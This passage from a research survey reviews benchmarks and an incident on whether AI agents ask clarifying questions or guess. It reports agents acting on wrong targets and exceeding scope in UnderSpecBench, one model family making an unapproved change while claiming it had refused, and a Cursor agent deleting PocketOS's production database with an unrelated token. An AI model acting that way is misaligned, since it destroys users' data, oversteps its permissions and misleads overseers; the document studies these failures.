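If the 13% also held for the most complex goals, Claude Code would be asking about a vague request in roughly 2% of those turns. Offering a choice between approaches can also reflect a gap in the request, since the user might have an unstated preference. Including all of those turns raises the figure to about 8%. Both figures are rough because the shares come from tasks of every complexity. They are in the same range as the 3% of turns in which Claude Code asked for clarification in the SWE-chat logs.

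Neither source can show how often Claude Code should have asked. If it guesses what the user wanted and carries on, the turn is logged as completed whether or not the guess was right. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It adds that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect how often it asks.

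The figures also describe one product from late 2025 and early 2026, made by Anthropic, which trains its models to ask about ambiguous tasks. They are weak evidence about other developers' agents or Anthropic's later models.

Developers seem to present asking fewer questions as a selling point of newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, lists asking for less guidance among its differences from earlier models, according to a summary by the website 4o4 AI. A guide from Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as able to take on problems that were too ambiguous for previous models. An agent may ask less because it finds more of the answers itself, which is an improvement, or because it guesses more readily, which is a step back. A user can't tell which has happened from the number of questions alone.

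## Do agents ask when the gap only shows up midway through the work?

A request to filter records by their overall rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names. Ambig-SWE's three-turn limit kept it from testing gaps like this one properly, but HIL-BENCH, Scale AI's benchmark of coding and database tasks, concentrates on them. When Elfeki and colleagues published it in April 2026, the best pass rates among four leading models were 38% on the database tasks and 12% on the software tasks. Newer models do much better, and the leader in December passed about 80% of all tasks. Both the early failure rate and the later improvement are probably larger than they would be on ordinary requests, because each task contains several gaps and the agent must close all of them to pass.

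### Building the tasks

Elfeki and colleagues took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers plain-language questions by writing SQL queries. Human annotators then rewrote each request and, where necessary, the code or database behind it. They also flattened each software project's version history, where an agent might have found the original answer.

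The finished tasks contain 1,131 blockers, three to five in each. Of these, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. In one database task, the user wants a count of "quick pit stops", and nothing defines how short a quick stop is. In another, the user refers to "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from person to person. In a third, the user asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

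Each blocker must meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, fit the context of the task, prevent a correct result if the agent gets it wrong, and have one exact answer. The agent must not be able to find that answer in its environment or guess it, and one blocker's answer must not reveal another's. These rules exclude values that an experienced developer would guess, such as port 8080 or three retries, but allow a precise timeout in milliseconds. Each task also went through five or six rounds of human review.

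There were also two automatic checks. The pass rate had to stay within the 5% limit without the ask tool, and it had to approach 90% for at least one model when all the answers were supplied, which shows that the task is otherwise doable. The second check is limited, because a task that one model can do may still be too hard for the others. On the software tasks, three of the four models had pass rates of only about two thirds to 70% even with all the answers supplied.

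### Gaps that the request doesn't reveal

To test whether agents discover gaps by working on the task, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the ask tool but took away its other tools, so it couldn't inspect the database, run queries or look up business definitions. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it had all its tools. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since the conflicting statements often both appear in the request. Missing and ambiguous details accounted for most of the drop. An agent can't tell, for example, whether "quick" is a defined term until it has looked for the definition.

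This result comes from one model on one kind of task, and some of the drop may come from the ask tool, which rejects broad questions. An agent that has seen the seven rating columns can ask which one the user means, while an agent that hasn't can only ask what "overall rating" refers to, which the tool may not accept. A person would probably answer both questions. Still, a fall from 63% to 11% is too large for wording alone to explain, and it counts against any setup in which the agent has to ask all its questions before it starts work.

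### Who answers the questions

According to Scale Labs' page of current results, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the system prompt in HIL-BENCH states that a knowledgeable human is available and instructs the agent to ask about anything it can't resolve from the environment. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent recognises when to ask, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would think to ask on its own.

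Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, responds to the agent's questions. It compares each one with a list of sample questions for every blocker in the task. If the question targets a blocker, the agent gets the prepared answer, and otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". A question can unlock only one blocker, even if it covers several, so an agent that puts four questions in one message gets one answer.

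This makes the scoring repeatable, but the simulated human sometimes rejects relevant questions. Elfeki and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels and found that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and that it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If an agent asks one relevant question about each of four blockers, the chance that the simulated human accepts all four is 0.91⁴, or about 69%. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" suggests that the detail doesn't matter.

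### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HIL-BENCH scores the questions separately from the finished work. Recall is the share of a task's blockers that the agent resolved by asking. Precision is the share of its questions that targeted a blocker. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which is too high for an agent that asks so many needless questions. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with only five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

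Ask-F1 can also favour an agent that is almost certain to fail. On the same task, an agent that asks two good questions and stops has 100% precision and 40% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 57%. An agent that resolves all five blockers with 20 questions has 25% precision and 100% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 40%. The first agent scores higher but is missing three of the five answers it needs. The pass rate has the opposite weakness, since surplus questions don't lower it. Elfeki and colleagues report both measures.

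### The results from April

In the paper's first version, agents had pass@3 scores of 86% to 91% on the database tasks with full information, and 5% to 38% when they had to ask. On the software tasks, they scored 64% to 88% with full information and 2% to 12% with the ask tool. Elfeki and colleagues revised most of the figures later that month, but their body text still quotes the old ranges. The table uses the revised figures, and all columns except the last are percentages.

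| Tasks | Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 1.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 | 6.6 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 4.5 |
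| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 | 1.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 | 1.8 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 4.7 |

The revision matters most for GPT-5.3 Codex, whose precision on the database tasks went from 25% to 55%. Codex asked 1.0 question per database task, and a task has about four blockers, so a precision of 55% implies a recall of about 14%, which matches the paper's table. A precision of 25% would imply a recall of about 6%. Codex asks rarely in both versions, but in the revised one its questions are about as good as Claude's.

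The question counts also show why Codex had so little chance of completing the tasks. Each question unlocks at most one blocker and every task has at least three, so an agent that averages about one question per task will usually fail.

All four models resolved fewer than 40% of the blockers in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues attribute this to the models' general engineering knowledge, which supplies a plausible default for almost any choice. For example, a model may handle a failed parse the way most programs do and miss that this program needs a particular fallback value. Database questions depend more on one organisation's definitions, for which a model is less likely to have a plausible default.

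### How each model family fails

Claude Sonnet 4 sorted more than 3,600 failures by type. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief without noticing a gap. When asked about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it queried a column called "economic_resilience" even though, according to the business notes, that column did not exist in the production database. Access to the ask tool hardly changed how these models failed, because they seldom found a reason to use it.

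On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task. This was more than the number of blockers, yet nearly two thirds of its questions missed them. Many were too broad for the ask tool to accept. It asked far fewer questions on the software tasks.

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, and often never ran the query that would have completed the task. On the software tasks, it asked the most questions of any model, 4.7 per task, but its recall was slightly lower than that of Gemini, which asked 2.7. About three in four of these questions from Claude received the reply "irrelevant question".

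Elfeki and colleagues report in their blog post that in 45% of Claude's alignment failures (9 of 20), Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Alignment failures are cases where a model pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and these 20 come from runs without an ask tool. With the tool available, the paper's tables put 8 of Claude's 20 alignment failures in this category, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. The models therefore differ much less on this point than the blog post suggests, although Claude was the only one that said outright that a task was infeasible.

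Most of the other patterns also depend on small groups. GPT-5.4 had only 14 tool-use failures in the database runs without the ask tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave consistent labels when it sorted the same failures again, but those labels could still be wrong, and humans only spot-checked them. The broad contrast between asking too little and asking too vaguely is reliable because the question counts support it independently. The claim that each family has a stable "signature" from its training is less secure, partly because behavior also depends on the harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 asked early in one harness and explored first in another, although the gap between full information and asking persisted in every harness tested.

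### Four chances to miss something

Claude's recall on the database tasks was about 60%, much higher than a pass rate in the thirties. The difference comes mostly from the number of blockers. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of its attempts.

| Blockers in the task | All resolved in one attempt | All resolved in at least one of three attempts |
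|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 94% |
| 3 | 22% | 52% |
| 4 | 13% | 34% |
| 5 | 8% | 22% |

The rule of thumb works well for the two models that asked a lot. With four blockers per task, Claude's recall of 61.2% predicts a pass@3 of about 36%, and it scored 39.3%. Gemini's recall predicts 32%, and it scored 35.3%. Neither prediction accounts for mistakes in the query itself, which would lower both slightly.

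The rule fails badly for GPT-5.4. With a recall of 22.7%, it should have passed fewer than 1% of the database tasks, but it passed 17.3%. A likely explanation is that its questions were unevenly spread, with several on some tasks and none on others. HIL-BENCH's independence criterion only requires that the answer to one blocker not reveal the answer to another, so the chances of noticing them can still be correlated. An agent that has found one blocker may well look harder for the next, and would then resolve all four more often than the rule predicts. Three attempts by the same model are not independent either, because a model that overlooks a blocker once will probably overlook it again. This has the opposite effect, so the good fit for Claude and Gemini may be partly due to the two errors cancelling out.

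### The scores since April

On 5 December 2026, the top models on the leaderboard were Muse Wonder 1.0, with a pass@3 of 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 (77.3%) and Grok 4.7 (76.0%). GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%. The margins of error are 4 to 5 points, so the order of the top three means little. Meta now advertises this ability, saying on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page that the model "asks for input when needed". That model scores 66.9%.

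Some of the rise since April comes from higher scores for existing models. On the two kinds of task combined, Claude Opus 4.6 has gone from 24% to 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.4 has stayed between 9% and 10%. Scale Labs gives no reason, and the text on its page still describes 24% as the best result. The settings or the scoring presumably changed for the first two models. The leader's score is still more than double Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3%.

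The multiplying effect exaggerates progress just as it exaggerated the original failure. Under the same assumptions as before, an agent that resolved 80% of blockers instead of 60% would pass 79% of four-blocker tasks in three attempts, up from 34%. If that is roughly what happened, the best agents of December still miss about one blocker in five.

Two other explanations are possible. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public along with their answers, so newer models may have trained on some of them or on similar ones. The ranking also uses pass@3, which an agent can improve by asking far more questions, so a high rank doesn't show that an agent asks well. Ask-F1 and a separate score for the 100 private tasks would help distinguish these explanations from better judgement.

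How much of the original gap remains is also unclear, because the leaderboard shows only runs with the ask tool. On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page in October, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the fully specified software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. It scores 57.0% on HIL-BENCH. The two scores come from different tasks and harnesses, so the difference doesn't measure how much missing information lowers performance, but coding skill probably no longer limits such a model.

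### Requests with a single gap

Failure rates in HIL-BENCH are probably higher than they would be for a request that omits one detail. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each blocker would resolve a lone blocker 60% of the time, but would less often resolve every blocker in a task with several. Many ordinary gaps are also easier because the obvious guess is right, and Elfeki and colleagues deliberately removed all such gaps. A human colleague would also understand a broad question that the ask tool rejects, and could answer four questions in one message.

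Recall is a better guide than pass rate to ordinary work, though an imperfect one. In April, the best recall was 61% on the database tasks and 36% on the software tasks, so even with a single gap and a prompt telling them to ask, agents would often have gone ahead without the answer. Pass rates may be a better guide to long projects with many undocumented decisions, where one wrong assumption can spoil the result, as it can in these tasks.

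A single gap might also be harder to notice than one of four gaps. In HIL-BENCH, an agent that always suspects something is missing is always right, and the paper reports no runs in which agents had both a complete request and the ask tool. It therefore can't show how often agents would question a user who had already told them everything they needed, which Ambig-SWE could show because it mixed full issues with summaries.

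## What happens when an agent guesses on systems it can damage?

An agent that guesses wrong in HIL-BENCH fails a test, but one with access to a live system might delete the wrong data or take a service offline. UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, measures what agents do with unclear requests for this kind of work. Depending on the model and harness, agents touched a wrong object or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted. In AM-Bench, agents that didn't know the limits mostly revealed this by opening protected material, but the tasks in UnderSpecBench also let them change and delete things.

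### One operation in 32 wordings

The 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Ji and colleagues modelled each on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. In one incident they cite, a GitLab cleanup policy deleted every stored image. In another, an engineer accidentally deleted the component that routed traffic to live services.

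Each task has one environment and one safe action, and only the request changes. Suppose a team has several saved checkpoints of a model and wants one deleted. "Delete checkpoint 0412" is clear, "Delete the old checkpoint" leaves it unclear which checkpoint is meant, and "Sort out checkpoint 0412" leaves it unclear what to do with it. Ji and colleagues varied the requests across four levels of clarity about the intent, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of possible damage, which gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 requests in total.

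After each run, a script inspects what changed in the environment to check whether the agent carried out the intended action, whether it touched a wrong target, and whether it exceeded the permitted scope. A run is a safe success if the agent carried out the intended action and made neither error. It is an overstep if the agent made either error. In the published totals, 84% to 95% of the runs with a wrong target also exceeded the scope.

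### The share of runs and the share of actions

The overstep range of 55.8% to 67.8% is a share of the runs in which the agent acted, as the results table shows, although the paper's abstract says only "runs". For Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, 21.4% of all runs were safe successes and 27.0% were oversteps, so the agent acted in 48.4% of runs, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8%. As a share of all runs, oversteps ranged from 27.0% to 46.3%.

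| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
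| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted most often. Haiku held back in about half of its runs, yet its actions were no more accurate than DeepSeek's. If an agent asked mainly in the cases where it would otherwise have gone wrong, its remaining actions should have been more accurate. This suggests that Haiku chose poorly when to hold back, although the two models may also differ in skill.

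Neither percentage predicts how often agents cause accidents in practice. Every wording counts equally, and 30 of the 32 are less than fully clear about the operation or the target. People who run live systems may well word their requests more carefully.

### An unclear target does the most harm

The next table averages over all the agents and compares the clearest wording with the vaguest for each of the three scales. For possible damage, it compares the lower level with the higher. The first column of figures covers all runs, and the others cover only runs in which the agent acted.

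| What the wording changed | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Clarity of the intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Agents acted a little less often when the target was unclear, but not nearly enough to offset the drop in accuracy. Multiplying the columns shows that oversteps rose from about 23% of all runs to about 54%. According to the logs, this happened because the agents looked around, found an object that plausibly fitted the request, and acted on it without checking that it was the one the user meant.

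Vague intent did less harm because the environment can supply what the request leaves out. An agent told to "deal with" a failed deployment can often work out what to do if only one has failed, but if four have, nothing in the environment shows which one the user means.

Even when the target was clearest, agents overstepped in 32% of the runs in which they acted. Three quarters of those requests were vague about the intent, which accounts for some of the oversteps. Others may come from the scoring, which credits only one safe action per task. Ji and colleagues admit that an agent may occasionally take a defensible alternative that earns no credit.

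### Agents ask when they can name what is missing

Agents asked about the target more often as it became less certain. Vague intent had a less regular effect. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, then in 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% as intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the options an agent can offer in a question. An agent that sees four failed deployments can list them and ask which one the user means. A request with a vague aim gives the agent no such list, so at the vaguest level it falls back on guessing or stops without asking.

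This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Haiku still asked more often when intent was vaguest than when it was clearest. In AM-Bench, agents asked most often when the goal was missing, which is hard to overlook and easy to ask about. A request that names an activity, even loosely, may give an agent just enough to start work.

The harness affected what an agent did when it held back. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. In OpenCode, 25.7% of its runs ended with a plan, an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference comes from whether the harness has a built-in way to ask the user, but they didn't test this. DeepSeek V4 took no action in 17% of runs, and about two thirds of those apparently ended without a question, a refusal or a plan.

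### Possible damage barely changed what agents did

In UnderSpecBench, agents acted in 65.5% of runs at the lower level of possible damage and 64.0% at the higher one, though it is reasonable to expect them to act less often when a wrong guess could do wide or permanent damage. The difference was small for all five combinations of model and harness. Claude Code with Haiku asked slightly more often at the higher level, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0% at the lower level.

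The result shows that a warning in the request can't be relied on to slow these agents down. It doesn't prove that agents ignore danger, because the scale has only two levels, and the environment and safe action are the same in both. An agent that judged the risk by inspecting the system rather than the wording of the request would have found the same system each time.

What the agent could reach mattered much more. Ji and colleagues grouped the tasks by the part of the system they concern. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% of runs on tracking work items, 16.0% on releasing software and 37.6% on configuring dependencies. In these areas, the safe action usually changes one object. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. There, many services share the same settings for routing, alerts or storage limits, so an agent that edits them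 to fix one service can change the others too. The 77.2% is rough because it comes from only three tasks, but the contrast with the simpler areas is large.

### How far these results carry over

Ji and colleagues ran the tasks in containers, isolated and simplified copies of real systems. A human operator would know things that the containers leave out, such as which service a colleague complained about that morning. The team also switched off confirmations, so the agents never had to wait for approval. That probably matters a great deal, since agents in Qu and colleagues' tests acted out of scope much less often in the harness that asks before continuing.

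Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are also small, cheap models. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) found that more capable models do less damage. He ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run. A model with 8 billion parameters did damage on seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 on one. The tasks don't vary how clear the request is, so this is evidence about damage in general. The models also come from different developers, so it's hard to attribute the difference to capability alone.

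Opus 4.6 got only one task wrong, which required a review board's approval before a change. It made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and three runs would all miss it about 60% of the time. Pass@3 is a particularly bad measure here because it hides any damage done in the failed attempts. Reading the agent's messages isn't enough either, because one family of models made the unapproved change while saying it had refused.

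### Newer models check when they get a sign

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the newest models. In its tests, a user asks an agent to take an irreversible step on a named record, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when two reservations match the name. The request stayed the same while the agent's search results varied. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, for 36 earlier models and for the newest three (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

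| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search showed a total of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. Most earlier models could report the total when asked separately, but many still cancelled the reservation they could see.

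No model can solve the problem in the second row by being careful. If everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one Sophia Silva or two, it must be equally likely to act before asking in both cases. A more cautious agent would interrupt users with only one matching reservation just as often as users with two. The search tool has to indicate that there are other matches. Zhao and colleagues had a language model annotate 418 real lookup tools. Among those that came from agent toolkits and servers and limited their results, about two in five gave no sign of further matches. Most of these return at least ten records, though, so a clash between two would normally still be visible.

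The team added a second customer with the same name and postal code to tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop. The lookup tool returns only the first match, which hides the other. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether it was the right one. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

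Changing the tool to return every match cut the changes agents made without asking to about 1%, but agents then revealed the other customer's details in roughly a third of conversations. A third version of the tool asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. This prevented both problems by design, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about as many as when there was only one matching customer. This version depends on the customer knowing the address and giving it truthfully.

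Users can also help by stating what they assume. Zhao and colleagues tested requests such as one to delete a folder that a search had shown to contain one item. Agents using 27 earlier models that were reliable on the simple cases deleted or otherwise acted in 67% of runs. Adding "It is empty" to the request lowered this to 28%, apparently because the agents compared the claim with the record. But adding "There is only one" to the flight request raised the share of runs in which agents acted from 65% to 78%, even though the search had counted two.

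Reversibility did change behaviour in one test. When 13 earlier models got a tool to undo the action, those that had held back acted more often. That is sensible if the agent mentions its doubt, so that the user knows to check. But of the 12 models that acted, 11 mentioned their doubt in at most half of those runs.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

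The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held production data, and a single command deleted it in nine seconds.

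Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane's customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

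Crane doesn't quote the instruction, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. At most, it left open what to do about mismatched credentials, and the agent could have settled that by asking. Both companies agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything. Crane had set rules for the project, and by the agent's account these included one against guessing. Another rule forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them, though its wording covered only git, the tool that tracks changes to code.

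In its written "confession", the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it acted on the wrong target, much like the agents in UnderSpecBench, but the uncertainty came from the hosting system, not the request. The agent could have checked which environment used the volume without asking anyone. The confession is weak evidence about its reasons, though. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, such a text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation, and here the agent was responding to a demand for an explanation.

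Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave full access to the account. He says that every Railway token works this way. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but a deletion command sent directly to its API took effect at once. The same command also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

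A token limited to staging could not have deleted production data, and a delay before the deletion would have given PocketOS time to cancel it. A clearer request might have kept the agent from trying, but the narrower token would have stopped it however the user had worded the task.

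## How much does asking recover, and when is a question worth its cost?

A narrow access token limits the damage of a wrong guess, but when only the user knows a detail, the agent has to ask for it. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues reran the shortened tasks with a tool for asking questions. The largest gain was 32 points, and some models gained nothing because they hardly asked. It is harder to tell whether the questions were worth the user's time, since LHAW doesn't assign a value to that time.

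### The same variants with an ask tool

LHAW's ask tool passes a question to a language model that has the original request and the segments removed from it. This simulated user answers questions about those segments and tells the agent to use its own judgement about anything else. The first three numeric columns give pass@3 in percent.

| Source | Model | Complete | Shortened | Shortened, with ask tool | Gain per question |
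|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 0.15 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 0.07 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 0.16 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 0.15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 0.06 |
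| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0.00 |

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost. On TheAgentCompany, where the tasks were hard even with complete instructions, the five models gained only 4 to 7 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on SWE-Bench Pro because it asked questions in only 11% of its runs. It solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants without the question tool and 48% with it, so about half still failed even though someone with the answer was available. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average share of checkpoints met rose by 7 points, so that measure can move that much by chance. GPT-5.2 rose 8.1 points on the same measure.

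GPT-5.2's 22-point gain in pass@3 is probably too high. The model ended up scoring higher than it did on the complete tasks, and the whole gain came from the 31 outcome-critical variants, which were probably selected because GPT-5.2 had failed them. It would have solved a few of those on a second try without asking.

Asking helped most when the missing detail mattered most. On the outcome-critical variants of MCP-Atlas, it raised the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.5 solved from 14% to 70%. On the benign variants, the model already solved 90% without asking, so it had little to gain. Asking also helped the same model more when two segments were missing (42 points) than when one was (13 points). Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to supply in those cases. Another possibility is that a request missing two segments looks more obviously incomplete.

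### What each question bought

Gain per question is the rise in score divided by the number of questions the agent asked across all its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in its 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas variants and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. There are 100 variants, so each point is one more variant solved, and the model asked about six questions for each. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked roughly 480 questions, or 15 for each additional variant solved.

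The ratio makes agents that rarely ask look better than they should. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest value in LHAW, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, but its gain there was 4.8 points, or about four variants out of 85, which could easily be due to chance.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent adjusts to how busy the user is. They added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt describing the user as a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer, a standard user who is working on other things but available, or a busy executive who should not be disturbed unless a wrong assumption would cause a factual failure.

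| Note about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Rise in the share of checkpoints met |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Standard user | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 124 questions in the executive condition added about 0.13 points each. Moving from no note to the supervisor added 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or 0.03 points per question. Scores vary too much between runs to rank the last few rows, but the gain per question clearly shrinks. The agent also seemed able to roughly distinguish optional questions from necessary ones. It called the tool 0.99 times per attempt on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor, and 0.22 times on benign variants with the executive.

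A language model then checked the attempts that included questions for faults. The most common fault was poor wording, usually several questions packed into one. The model found poor wording in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It also flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little in 31%. Asking too little was the more serious fault, since it appeared in 26% of all these attempts but 48% of those that failed.

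GPT-5.2 tends to put several questions in one message. This did little visible harm on MCP-Atlas, where no other model gained more, but it would hurt GPT-5.2 in HIL-BENCH, where the ask tool answers only one point per message.

### When a question pays for itself

A question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would cause, exceeds the harm of interrupting the user.

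Suppose a company has two sales teams, and an agent told to send the report to the sales team is 80% sure which one the user means. If it picks the wrong team, the user spends 40 minutes apologising and sorting things out, so guessing wastes an average of 8 minutes (0.2 × 40). Answering a question takes the user perhaps 3 minutes, including the time to get back into other work, so the agent should ask. If the agent is only drafting an email that the user will check, fixing the recipient takes at most 5 minutes. Guessing then wastes an average of at most 1 minute, so the agent should choose the more likely team without asking.

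By the same rough arithmetic, at 3 minutes a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 18 minutes of user time in LHAW for each extra MCP-Atlas variant it solved, and GPT-5.2 used about 45. A user who makes each request once would spend less time, because these totals include the questions from three attempts at every variant. Still, GPT-5.2's questions would take more time than they saved on a task the user could do by hand in ten minutes.

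A question is also useless if no answer would change what the agent does. Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its value of information, and *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) used this idea to rank clarifying questions. In one task from Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a candy blend without knowing that two ingredient prices have changed. The new glucose-syrup price cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The new maltose price changes the best recipe, so asking about it is useful.

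Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, turn the idea into a rule for agents that call tools. The agent lists the calls the user might want and gives each a probability. The value of a question q is

value(q) = E[max π(c | q, r)] − max π(c)

where π(c) is the probability that call c is the right one, r is the user's answer, and E averages over the possible answers. In words, it is how much more likely the agent's best call is to be right after the answer than before.

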